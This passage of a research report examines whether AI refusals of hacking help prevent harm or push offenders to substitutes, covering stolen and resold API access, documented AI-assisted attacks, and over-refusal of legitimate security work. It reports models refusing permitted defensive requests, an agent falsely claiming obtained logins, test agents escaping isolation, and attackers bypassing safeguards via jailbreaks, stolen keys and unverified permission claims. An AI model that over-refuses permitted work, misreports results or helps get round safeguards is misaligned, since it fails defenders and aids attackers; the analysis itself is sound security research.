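| 4 | The frontier assistant as sold, with the open model available | Success when refused users can switch |

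Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show what the frontier assistant adds for people who already have the open model. Group 4 would show how many participants switch after a refusal and how much time they lose, although volunteers who know about the open model may switch more readily than real offenders.

Such a trial would need about 200 people in each group, or 800 in total, to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 20% one by the usual statistical standards. Researchers could use fewer people if they recorded how many steps of the attack each person completed. They would also have to work quickly, because within six months a new open model might catch up with the frontier assistant they tested.

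## Stolen and resold access to frontier models

An offender who can buy access to a frontier model doesn't have to wait for an open model to catch up. Unlike the other substitutes, resold access gives him, at least in principle, the same ability that the developer tried to withhold. Its value to him depends on its price, how long it lasts and whether the seller is honest.

A model still refuses requests made through a stolen account, but the account helps an offender who is looking for a jailbreak. Finding one can take many attempts, and the provider may close the account in the meantime. An offender who is using someone else's account and can buy another cheaply can keep trying.

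### How stolen access reaches a buyer

Programmers sometimes leave an API key in code that they publish, and thieves search for these keys automatically. Thieves also steal keys and logins from companies they break into. Some sellers sell single accounts, while others pool many keys behind one service, which can keep running when a victim replaces a key. Other sellers add a jailbreak and sell the result under a new name, as the seller of the Grok-based WormGPT did.

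Rapid7 says that stolen access and free tools are often the default at the cheap end of the criminal AI market. It reproduces forum advertisements for stolen accounts but gives no sales volumes or prices, so this claim is a vendor's impression. It also warns that a company's account may contain source code, customer data or legal drafts. Some buyers may want that material more than access to the model.

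### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented case began in late July 2024, when Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited content. The keys gave access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Providers often offered several levels of service and payment.

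According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group gave users a simple program for requesting images, a relay that forwarded their requests with stolen keys, and instructions for making harmful content. Users made thousands of images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The case therefore provides a lot of evidence about how the trade works but very little about demand for hacking help.

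Microsoft's two accounts, both from 27 February 2025, differ on the source of the keys. In its public announcement, Microsoft says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but in its complaint it says it does not know exactly how the group obtained all of them. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint's claims are allegations in a civil suit, not court findings.

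The complaint describes seven users. Four allegedly made abusive images, while the other three had access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules. Those three may have wanted cheap use of an expensive model, or may have been curious. This suggests that some customers had reasons other than getting around refusals, though seven people whom Microsoft chose to sue are not a representative sample. According to a tip emailed to Microsoft's lawyers, one relay had over 3,500 users, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

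Microsoft sued in Virginia in December 2024. A federal judge authorised it to seize a website central to the scheme, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, as Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records. Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to a server it controlled and used the evidence it gathered to name four defendants in February. They appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

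Some users went quiet after the seizure. Others blamed each other or published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and informants named key figures. In March 2025, Microsoft (2025) referred the case to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of cases that runs to June 2026, says the operation cut off Storm-2139's revenue. The list mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other cases, but neither for Storm-2139. Microsoft gives no count of customers before and after the operation, so its claim is hard to check. Many booters returned within a day of a seizure, and Storm-2139's customers may have had alternatives too. Some of the defendants allegedly ran versions of the relay that worked with Google's models or those of several other companies.

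### What researchers found when they tested resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied a related trade in unofficial access through what they call shadow APIs. These services claim to sell access to well-known commercial models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it, and don't disclose how they obtain it. Such resale breaks the developers' terms but doesn't necessarily involve stolen keys.

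The researchers began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of those (23%) used at least one shadow API. They then searched other public code for the same services and identified 17 shadow APIs in total, used in 187 papers.

These customers were writing academic papers, not trying to commit crimes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the demand to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. Most of these researchers worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. A large market for unofficial access can therefore exist even if its customers aren't trying to avoid refusals.

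Customers did not always get the model they paid for. The researchers tested 24 connections to named models at three popular services by fingerprinting, which means sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed this test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google but about 37% through the resellers.

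A fingerprint can support a claim that a seller substituted another model but can't prove it, and the results do not cover the other 14 services. They still cast doubt on the main attraction of resold access. An offender whose exploit fails may not know whether the task was too hard for a frontier model or whether the seller gave him a cheaper one. He would also struggle to get his money back, because individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

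Resellers' models also differed from the official ones in safety behaviour. Some scored slightly lower for harmful answers, while others scored nearly twice as high. A user who switches to a reseller after a refusal may therefore get fewer refusals or more.

### What gets in a buyer's way

According to Microsoft's complaint, Azure's monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns, and staff can review the requests it flags. Microsoft normally emails the customer and gives them a chance to respond before suspending access. If the key was stolen, that email goes to the victim, who has good reason to replace the key. The offender then loses access but remains anonymous and can buy another key, so monitoring slows him down but may not stop him.

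Filters outside the model are harder to avoid by buying a new account. Azure's filter checks both the request and the answer, so a jailbreak that works on the model may still fail at the filter. Storm-2139's users evidently got past it many times, but the complaint does not include the number of attempts the filter blocked. The filter's standard categories were hate, sex, violence and self-harm, with an optional detector for jailbreaks. A plain request for an exploit fits none of these, so blocking it would have depended largely on the model's training. The cybersecurity filters that Anthropic and OpenAI now use are more relevant to hacking.

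Jailbreaks also expire, often within days, so a seller who charges by the month has to keep finding new ones.

Identity checks make it harder to open an account but do not prevent someone from stealing an existing one. They can also make some accounts more attractive to thieves. Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen the content filters and others turn off abuse monitoring, and a thief with such a customer's key might benefit from the same exceptions. Verified access to hacking help creates a similar risk, so those accounts need better protection than a key that works for anyone who copies it. Microsoft advises customers to use identity-based sign-in instead of keys for important systems.

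Fraud by sellers is another obstacle, as the fake offers of Claude on forums show. To compare its effect with that of safeguards, let r be the chance that a buyer receives the real model and j the chance that he then gets it to answer despite its safeguards. If either fails, he is left with p0, his chance of success without AI. His chance of success with resold access is then

pS = p0 + r·j·(pF − p0)

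Suppose again that pF is 0.10 and p0 is 0.03, and that 1,000 refused offenders all try to buy access. All the numbers below are invented.

| Chance of receiving the real model (r) | Successes if safeguards usually hold (j = 0.2) | Successes if safeguards usually fail (j = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 |

Without AI, 30 of the offenders would succeed, compared with 100 if the assistant answered everyone. When sellers are unreliable and safeguards usually hold, resold access adds only about six successes. Reliable sellers add seven more. If the safeguards also fail, the total rises to 87, so refusing achieves little.

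A refusal policy should therefore rely mainly on trained refusals and separate filters, which apply to whoever is using the account. Bans help by making repeated attempts more expensive. Sellers who cheat their buyers also limit access, but a provider can't rely on that, because a seller who wants repeat customers has good reason to deliver. If the policy makes exceptions for verified users, it also depends on keeping their accounts secure.

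The calculation leaves out other substitutes. A buyer whose purchase fails can still use an open model, so p0 should be his chance of success with that model. Resold access then matters only for tasks where the frontier model is clearly better.

### Does the price measure the strength of safeguards?

Cheap, reliable access to a jailbroken frontier model would weaken the case for refusing, because anyone willing to pay could get the help anyway. Storm-2139 illustrates this risk, since its users made thousands of images that the safeguards should have blocked. But if people pay extra to avoid refusals, the refusals must be hindering them. The effect may depend on the user, since a small extra charge may deter a curious teenager but not a ransomware group.

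The full price of resold access is a poor measure of that cost. Buyers may be avoiding subscription fees, regional blocks or usage limits, or may not want an account in their own name. A better measure is

refusal premium = price of jailbroken access − price of ordinary resold access to the same model

The available prices can't be used to calculate what buyers pay to avoid safeguards. One forum seller offered Google subscriptions for $80 instead of the usual $250 a month. As far as the advertisement shows, these subscriptions had all their normal refusals, so the buyer was saving on fees and paying nothing to avoid safeguards. Forum users who wanted premium accounts because of usage limits and academic customers of shadow APIs also had reasons unrelated to refusals.

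The $300 monthly price of Xanthorox, a jailbroken Google model, is more likely than the price of an ordinary account to include a premium for avoiding refusals. But its customers were also paying for what the seller claimed was his own model, and for the privacy they thought this gave them. Microsoft mentions Storm-2139's payment tiers but doesn't give the prices. This evidence suggests that the prices of ordinary accounts mainly reflect fees, regional blocks and usage limits. It isn't enough to tell how much of a jailbroken service's price is due to refusals.

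Even a reliable figure for the premium would be easy to misread, because a service can split the cost of a jailbreak among its customers. Suppose keeping a jailbreak working takes $2,000 worth of work a month. A service with 200 subscribers, about as many as the leaked WormGPT had, could recover that cost by charging each of them $10 a month. A low premium would show that customers can get past the safeguards cheaply, but it would be weak evidence of how hard the safeguards are to break. They would still be a serious obstacle to someone working alone, who would have to do all the work.

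Fraud raises the real cost above the advertised price. If only 40% of sellers deliver and buyers can't tell which, someone who keeps buying $80 subscriptions will spend an average of $200 for each one that works, not far below the official price of $250. Even if no seller could get past the safeguards, scammers might still advertise jailbroken access at a low price.

Researchers could separate these effects by tracking the price of access to the same model, with and without a jailbreak, before and after the provider tightens its safeguards. If only the price of jailbroken access rose, the safeguards would be the likely cause. If both prices rose, the cause might be higher subscription fees or a shortage of stolen keys. They would also need to test what sellers deliver, because a seller may keep advertising a jailbreak that no longer works.

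## Which models attackers used in documented incidents

Reports of attacks sometimes show which model an attacker used, whether it refused, and what the attacker did next. They are the most direct evidence on whether attackers switch models after a refusal, but they describe very few refusals. Many of the reports come from AI providers that found misuse of their own models, and others come from security companies that found files an attacker left behind.

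Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole organisations' data and demanded money to keep it private. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) covers a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes break-ins to FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic into a company's network. Live Science reported on a theft of Mexican government records that the company Gambit Security had investigated. The last two cases in the table come from Cisco Talos, which collected logs of attackers' requests to AI programming tools.

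| Case | Model | Did it refuse? | What the attacker did next | What the model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Claude | Not reported | Continued until Anthropic closed the accounts | Stole logins, chose which data to take, set ransoms |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Claude | No refusal described, but the operators had to persuade it | Continued until Anthropic closed the accounts | 80–90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate |
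| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Claude and GPT-4.1 | No refusal described, but the attackers had to get past safeguards | Used both companies' models | Exploit scripts and a search for flaws |
| FortiGate firewalls, January to February 2026 | Models from at least two commercial providers | Not reported | Used the second provider for help inside a breached network | Attack plans and many scripts |
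| Attacks on Telegram apps | A model with refusals, then an uncensored one | Yes | Argued with the first model, then switched | Found and exploited flaws in working apps |
| Denial-of-service operator | One unnamed model | Yes, after writing the basic tool | Kept insisting | A working tool for someone who could barely program |

### Data extortion with Claude

The extortionist targeted at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude Code searched for targets, collected logins and analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. In its November report, Anthropic adds that the attacker began with compromised VPNs, the connections that let staff reach a company's network from outside, and that people still closely directed the work. Claude therefore contributed a great deal, but may not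 have provided the initial access.

Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude refused any of these requests. The case is good evidence that a frontier assistant can help with a serious crime, but it can't show whether a refusal would have prevented the crime or sent the attacker to another model.

The same 2025 report describes a ransomware seller who charged $400 to $1,200 per package. Anthropic thinks this person couldn't have written or fixed the essential parts without Claude. If so, the seller's chance of success without AI, p0 in the earlier inequality, was close to zero. But another model might have written the same code, in which case a refusal from Claude would have achieved much less.

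Anthropic's next major review, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), makes this gap explicit. It measures uplift by comparing an attacker who uses AI with the same attacker without it. Estimating marginal risk would require a comparison with the best available substitute, which the case studies don't attempt.

### GTG-1002 and the doubts about it

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a group it attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

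The operators built software that ran several copies of Claude Code at once and gave them access to ordinary penetration-testing tools. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

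Claude also wasted the operators' time by claiming to have obtained working logins when it hadn't, and by presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have had little to check because Anthropic names no victims in its report and lists none of the network addresses or malicious files that another security company could look for in its own records. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, mentions researchers who urge caution because the case has had little independent validation.

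The 80–90% figure also comes only from Anthropic, which inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests but didn't publish a calculation. Several requests per second shows that software was doing the work, but conventional scanning tools are at least as fast. The percentage measures activity rather than success, and by Anthropic's count most of the targets don't appear to have been breached.

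Anthropic has mixed incentives. The report embarrasses the company by showing that its product helped spies, but also advertises that product's abilities and recommends AI to defenders. A social media post quoted by The National (2026) made a similar complaint about unverifiable claims in the September 2026 report, though that report is easier to check because it gives network addresses and the names of malicious programs for several cases.

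Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, GTG-1002 is weak evidence on displacement. The operators evidently found it worthwhile to persuade Claude, even though a state-backed group could have afforded the hardware for a large open model. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking tasks in 2025, so the best ones may have been noticeably worse for this work at the time. If that lag applied here, an open model could have matched Claude's contribution by mid-2026, and the same group might now choose one instead.

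The case also offers some support for the argument that refusals can backfire. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, closed accounts, and notified victims and the authorities. No provider could have done this if the group had run an open model on its own machines. But Anthropic noticed the attack only after it had been under way for some time and some intrusions had already succeeded.

### Attackers who used more than one provider

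Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through weak passwords on firewalls that could be reached from the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves. AI-written scripts made it possible to try a great many firewalls.

The attacker used one commercial model for most of the programming and planning, and a second for more plans when stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave the second model a victim's complete network layout, including working logins, and asked how to reach more computers.

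AWS doesn't explain why the attacker used the second model. The first may have refused, but the attacker may instead have hit a usage limit or wanted a second opinion. AWS's article, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, doesn't name either provider. A repost names DeepSeek and Claude, but a repost is a poor source for a detail missing from the original.

The models extended the attacker's reach far more than the attacker's skill. Their instructions were accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, compile custom exploits, or work out why an exploit had failed. Most attempts on well-protected systems failed, and the attacker moved on to easier ones. This shift between victims is also displacement, but good security caused it rather than a refusal.

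A small group broke into nine Mexican government agencies using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Live Science. Gambit Security counted 195 million identities and tax records among the stolen data. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total probably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the attackers got past safeguards and used ChatGPT "at times". They could have turned to ChatGPT whenever Claude refused, or just as easily have used the two models for different jobs, and neither account shows which they did.

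OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) lists the use of several models as a trend among attackers. One of its examples is a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware. If attackers routinely have a second model open, switching after a refusal takes almost no effort, so s in the earlier inequality would be high for them.

### Claude in attacks during 2026

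Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026. One group in it spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic links it to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware and rewrote any program the products detected. Anthropic argues that this reverses an advantage defenders used to have, because a new detection made more work for attackers and could slow an operation down.

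Operators in the Chinese city of Changsha, two of them undergraduates, had Claude look for previously unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group tested exploits on its own copies of the products and also attempted attacks on government organisations that used them. Anthropic describes three successful intrusions out of about fifty targets.

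A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone with stolen API keys, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media companies. The attacker used an exploit, developed with Claude's help, for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Refusal policies are supposed to prevent this kind of help, but Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude refused any part of this work.

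Providers can also be slow to close attackers' accounts. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month. In another case, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. So even when a provider eventually stops an attacker, d should include only the harm that stopping them prevents, and much of the harm may already have happened.

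Some offenders want the most capable model they can get. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, none of which worked. This person already had stolen keys for several providers' models, so an ordinary frontier model was evidently not enough.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, and it points to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful tasks. The safeguards may be part of the reason, but offenders also had less time and opportunity to misuse Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected defenders. Offenders could also use the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, as everyone in the hacking cases did. For someone who can't get help from a provider's newest model,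 the nearest substitute may be an older model from the same provider.

### What attackers did after a refusal

The clearest case of an attacker switching models after a refusal comes from logs that Talos collected. A Spanish-speaking attacker had built an AI agent to look for flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused, and after arguing with it for a long time, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

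The agent found and exploited real flaws. In at least one app it copied a database with details of over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and it prepared a withdrawal. The refusal therefore delayed the attack but didn't prevent it.

Cisco Talos doesn't name either model or say whether the attacker ran the uncensored one privately. The flaws seem to have been fairly easy to exploit. One app, for example, still contained a developer setting that let anyone skip the login. A weaker model may be good enough to exploit mistakes like that and still fail against a well-protected company, so the case shows only that a substitute can work against targets with easy flaws.

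The other attackers Talos describes mostly kept using the model that had refused them. The denial-of-service operator, who seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions, already had a basic tool when the model began refusing. The operator kept asking for improvements, and the model repeatedly declined. Talos doesn't know how this ended, but notes that the operator could start selling attacks if the model could be made to help. The late refusals may therefore have mattered to someone who couldn't fix the code alone.

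A Brazilian operator got inconsistent responses from the model. It refused to run a known exploit against a company's website without written permission or to build a form for stealing passwords, but in other sessions it tried about 1.9 million passwords on a login page, none of which worked. Talos can't tell whether this person was a legitimate tester, an offender or both.

In another set of logs, an apparent beginner was looking for security flaws to report for money. The model often required proof of authorisation, but sometimes continued when the user insisted. Across the logs, attackers generally got past refusals with unverified claims of permission, not with sophisticated jailbreaks.

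Talos concludes that safeguards accomplished little. They did slightly better than that in its own cases, where one attacker lost considerable time and another had to struggle for every repair. But Talos is right that neither refusal stopped an attack before the attacker had something usable.

Two more refusals involved propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. In the Anthropic case, Claude refused to help a Russian propagandist accuse named people in the Central African Republic of being militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The propagandist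 rewrote the story around anonymous sources instead.

The second refusal helped, because the replacement was less dangerous to the people concerned. Neither case is good evidence about hacking, because a propaganda office with hundreds of staff can write its own plan, while a beginner who needs an exploit usually can't write one.

| Response to a refusal | Published examples in hacking | Published examples in propaganda |
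|---|---|---|
| Rephrased or insisted | Denial-of-service operator, would-be flaw finder | Russian propagandist |
| Changed commercial provider | None with a refusal as the stated reason | None |
| Moved to an uncensored model | Attacker on Telegram apps | None |
| Continued without the provider's model | None | Campaign against Japan's prime minister |
| Gave up | None | None |

Only one documented hacking case includes the whole sequence from refusal to uncensored model to successful attack. It proves that s is above zero, which forum users' complaints had already made likely, but one case is too little evidence to estimate whether s is 5% or 95%.

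### Positive Technologies' 55 cases

Positive Technologies analysed 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks for the same study that examined the leaked WormGPT code. According to Коммерсантъ, attackers used AI to gather information about targets, write malicious code, process stolen data and extort victims. A model acted autonomously or almost autonomously in only five of the 55 cases (9%).

Those five include lawful searches for vulnerabilities and tests in which AI agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into real systems, so at most three of the 55 were autonomous operations by attackers. The escapes are irrelevant to displacement because no offender chose the model or received a refusal.

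The review is a useful check on Anthropic's statement that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its September report. Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical misuse. The review's 55 cases aren't a random sample either, since somebody had to discover and publish each one. We therefore can't use either source to calculate what share of all cyberattacks are autonomous. The newspaper's account also doesn't break the 55 cases down by model.

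### Why some attacks never appear in these reports

Anthropic can see how people use Claude, and OpenAI can see how they use ChatGPT, so each company will find attackers using its own models, whatever else those attackers do. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in the GTG-1002 report, but then says the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across frontier models, which its own data can't establish.

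A larger set of accounts has the same problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had closed for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds (67.3%) had used Claude for offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified all 832, so the data excludes offenders they missed. It also excludes anything the account holders did with other models, before or after losing their accounts.

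Someone who runs a model offline leaves much less evidence, and investigators can rarely tell from the finished malware which model wrote it. In the FortiGate case, Amazon recognised AI-written code from features such as comments that only repeat a function's name, but many models write code like that. Amazon knew about the two providers because the attacker had left plans and other files on a publicly accessible server.

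OpenAI also learned by accident about the offline models in the Chinese propaganda campaign. The user pasted progress reports into ChatGPT that mentioned models, mostly Chinese, running on the organisation's own machines. If the user had edited those reports with one of these models instead, OpenAI would probably never have found out.

Successful refusals are just as hard to observe. If someone asks for an exploit, is refused and gives up, no attack occurs, so there is no incident to investigate and little to report. A provider could count users who stop after a refusal, but would struggle to distinguish those who abandoned an attack from students, testers and offenders who moved to another service.

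Published cases can give a badly distorted picture of how often refused offenders switch models or give up. Suppose an assistant refuses 100 offenders, of whom 70 give up, 20 keep trying with the same assistant and 10 move to an open model. The provider publishes two of the 20 persistent cases, and a security company happens to find the files of one person who moved. In those three published cases, a third of the offenders switch models and none give up, when the true shares are 10% and 70%. These numbers are invented, and in reality switching could just as easily be more common than giving up.

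### What attackers' use of mainstream models proves

Frontier models appear in most of the well-documented attacks. This proves that their safeguards failed to stop some serious offenders, who found the models useful enough to pay for, argue with or steal. It fits what Hughes and colleagues found on the forums, where offenders who adopted AI mostly chose mainstream products and largely had the skills already.

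Attacks discovered by outsiders are better evidence that attackers prefer commercial models than the providers' own cases are, because Amazon and Gambit Security didn't start from one company's accounts. Both still found attackers using commercial models. Talos did too, but it studied logs left by programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which most people use with commercial models. It could easily have missed an attacker who used an open model through other software.

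Attackers may prefer mainstream models even if open models would also have worked. They may choose Claude Code because it is convenient and runs commands for them, or because they already use it for ordinary programming. Many also had little reason to switch. Cisco Talos found almost no refusals in the logs of one sophisticated group that had compromised several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. If an assistant seldom refuses, its popularity isn't evidence of what its users would do if it refused more often.

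The preference also cannot show that offenders would give up without these models. The Telegram attacker also began with a model that refused, and would have counted as another mainstream user if the logs had ended slightly earlier. Researchers would need to follow the same offenders across services after a refusal to measure displacement. A provider can follow them only until they leave, so it would need help from other providers or from investigators who recover the offenders' computers.

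## Refused security professionals and verified access

Offenders rarely explain why they changed models, but security professionals can say openly that they switched because a model refused to help. Penetration testers, malware analysts, students, and incident responders (who investigate break-ins and remove intruders) are the most likely to switch.

### Why defenders' requests look like attackers'

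All of these people work with attackers' material. A malware analyst may ask a model to make disguised code readable, and an incident responder may paste in the commands an intruder ran. Some of the people who fix flaws also need working exploits. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says that exploiting a bug can be key to confirming that it is real and worth fixing. He doesn't think anyone can cleanly separate offensive from defensive work, since a request that helps one person repair code can lead another to a critical flaw.

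Students learning defence have the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how a persistence mechanism works, meaning the method malware uses to stay on a computer. Someone could ask this in order to remove malware or to write it.

### How often assistants refuse legitimate security work

Campbell and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to break into), 34.3% about malware analysis, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

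Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they appear to have sorted real requests by keyword, so the first group may also have asked for riskier things. Their own analysis supports this, because keywords and claims of permission predicted refusals little better than chance, while a program that compared the overall meaning of requests did much better. They also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so the 12.2% includes some answers that were merely unhelpful.

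*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that divides penetration testing into stages, found far fewer refusals. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused in six of 648 attempts to write or revise exploits. The benchmark counted a response as a refusal only if it clearly did not attempt the task, which probably explains part of the difference. Technical faults can also distort refusal counts. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026), a study of 400 automated attacks, the software recorded a refusal whenever Anthropic's servers were overloaded.

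Both sets of refusal rates come from models that predate the current safeguards. The most recent figures are OpenAI's own, from *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). They cover advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits, and include the general model GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) and two models that OpenAI trained for security work.

| Source | Model | Requests | Refused or not completed |
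|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Students defending live systems | 19.5% |
| Campbell and colleagues | GPT-4o | Same | 10.2% |
| Campbell and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B (open) | Same | 6.6% |
| *PentestEval* | Several, 2024–2025 | Writing or revising exploits | 0.93% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Advanced offensive requests | 98.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Same | 42.7% |
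| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Same | 5.0% |

OpenAI chose requests that its general model was likely to refuse, so the 98.5% figure does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all security work. The company does not publish the number of requests. The test measured whether a model would answer, not whether the answer worked.

Anthropic has released a much lower figure for its Fable 5 model, which can pass security questions to an older, less capable model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about hacking, so a penetration tester could be blocked far more often. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a newer filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new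 model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models that August, but gives no number.

### Why claiming permission does not help

In the student competition, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim and asked again, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%, which is good evidence that the claim itself made the models more likely to refuse. Requests that combined a claim of permission with an attacker's vocabulary were refused 50% of the time. That figure deserves less weight, because the published percentages imply that the group contained only about ten requests.

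Campbell and colleagues regard this as a failure and want models to consider more of the conversation when judging a user's intent. But there is some reason for suspicion, since the offenders in Cisco Talos' logs mostly got past refusals by claiming permission without proof. Ignoring stated intent, as Linder and colleagues propose, would not separate testers from offenders either.

Verified access checks the person instead of the prompt. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving in April from restricting what models do towards checking who uses them. Passing a passport and company registration check is harder for an offender than claiming in a prompt to be a security researcher.

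### Professionals who switched

Nobody appears to have published a count of professionals who changed models because of refusals. The closest survey figure indicates how many could be affected by them. The SANS Institute, a training organisation, surveyed 536 people in 2026, and its *SEC536* reports that 61% of practitioners used AI in red-team work (simulated attacks on an organisation). The survey's published summary doesn't give a figure for refusals or switching.

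The best-documented individual case is Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. With GLM-5.2 running on its own computers, the company finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

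Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* claims that switching models delayed the response, but neither Talos nor Hugging Face says by how long. The paper also calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained", although CAISI found that the model refuses most requests that state a malicious purpose. Talos' warning that the case is unusual is better supported, because Hugging Face's business is hosting open models and most security teams could not have switched so quickly.

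Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat and founded a conference on offensive AI, described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even in programmes meant to relax them. According to Begeek, he thinks this pushes serious researchers towards models such as GLM, which they can run locally. The red team that altered Kimi K2 is another example. Thompson is well placed to hear such stories, but they don't show how common the problem is.

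Security professionals may choose open models for reasons other than refusals. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, uses frontier models for reverse engineering but prefers local ones for finding flaws and writing exploits, because he does not want an unpublished flaw to leak from a cloud service or end up in a future model's training data. He also finds vetted programmes patronising, but he would probably keep his local models even if every refusal disappeared. A survey of only which models professionals use would wrongly count him as displaced by refusals.

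### What a switch costs

Open models trail frontier models by some months, so switching to one can mean weaker help. The difference is small when a responder needs help reading logs, as Hugging Face did, and larger when a tester needs a complete exploit for a well-protected program. A model tuned for security work may narrow the gap on familiar tasks.

The supply of substitutes may also get worse. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive abilities of their models in November 2026, while Alibaba withheld the parameters of its latest flagship. Professionals can keep using GLM-5.3 and other models they have already downloaded. But if later open models are deliberately made weaker at hacking, both testers and offenders will lose more capability when they leave a frontier assistant.

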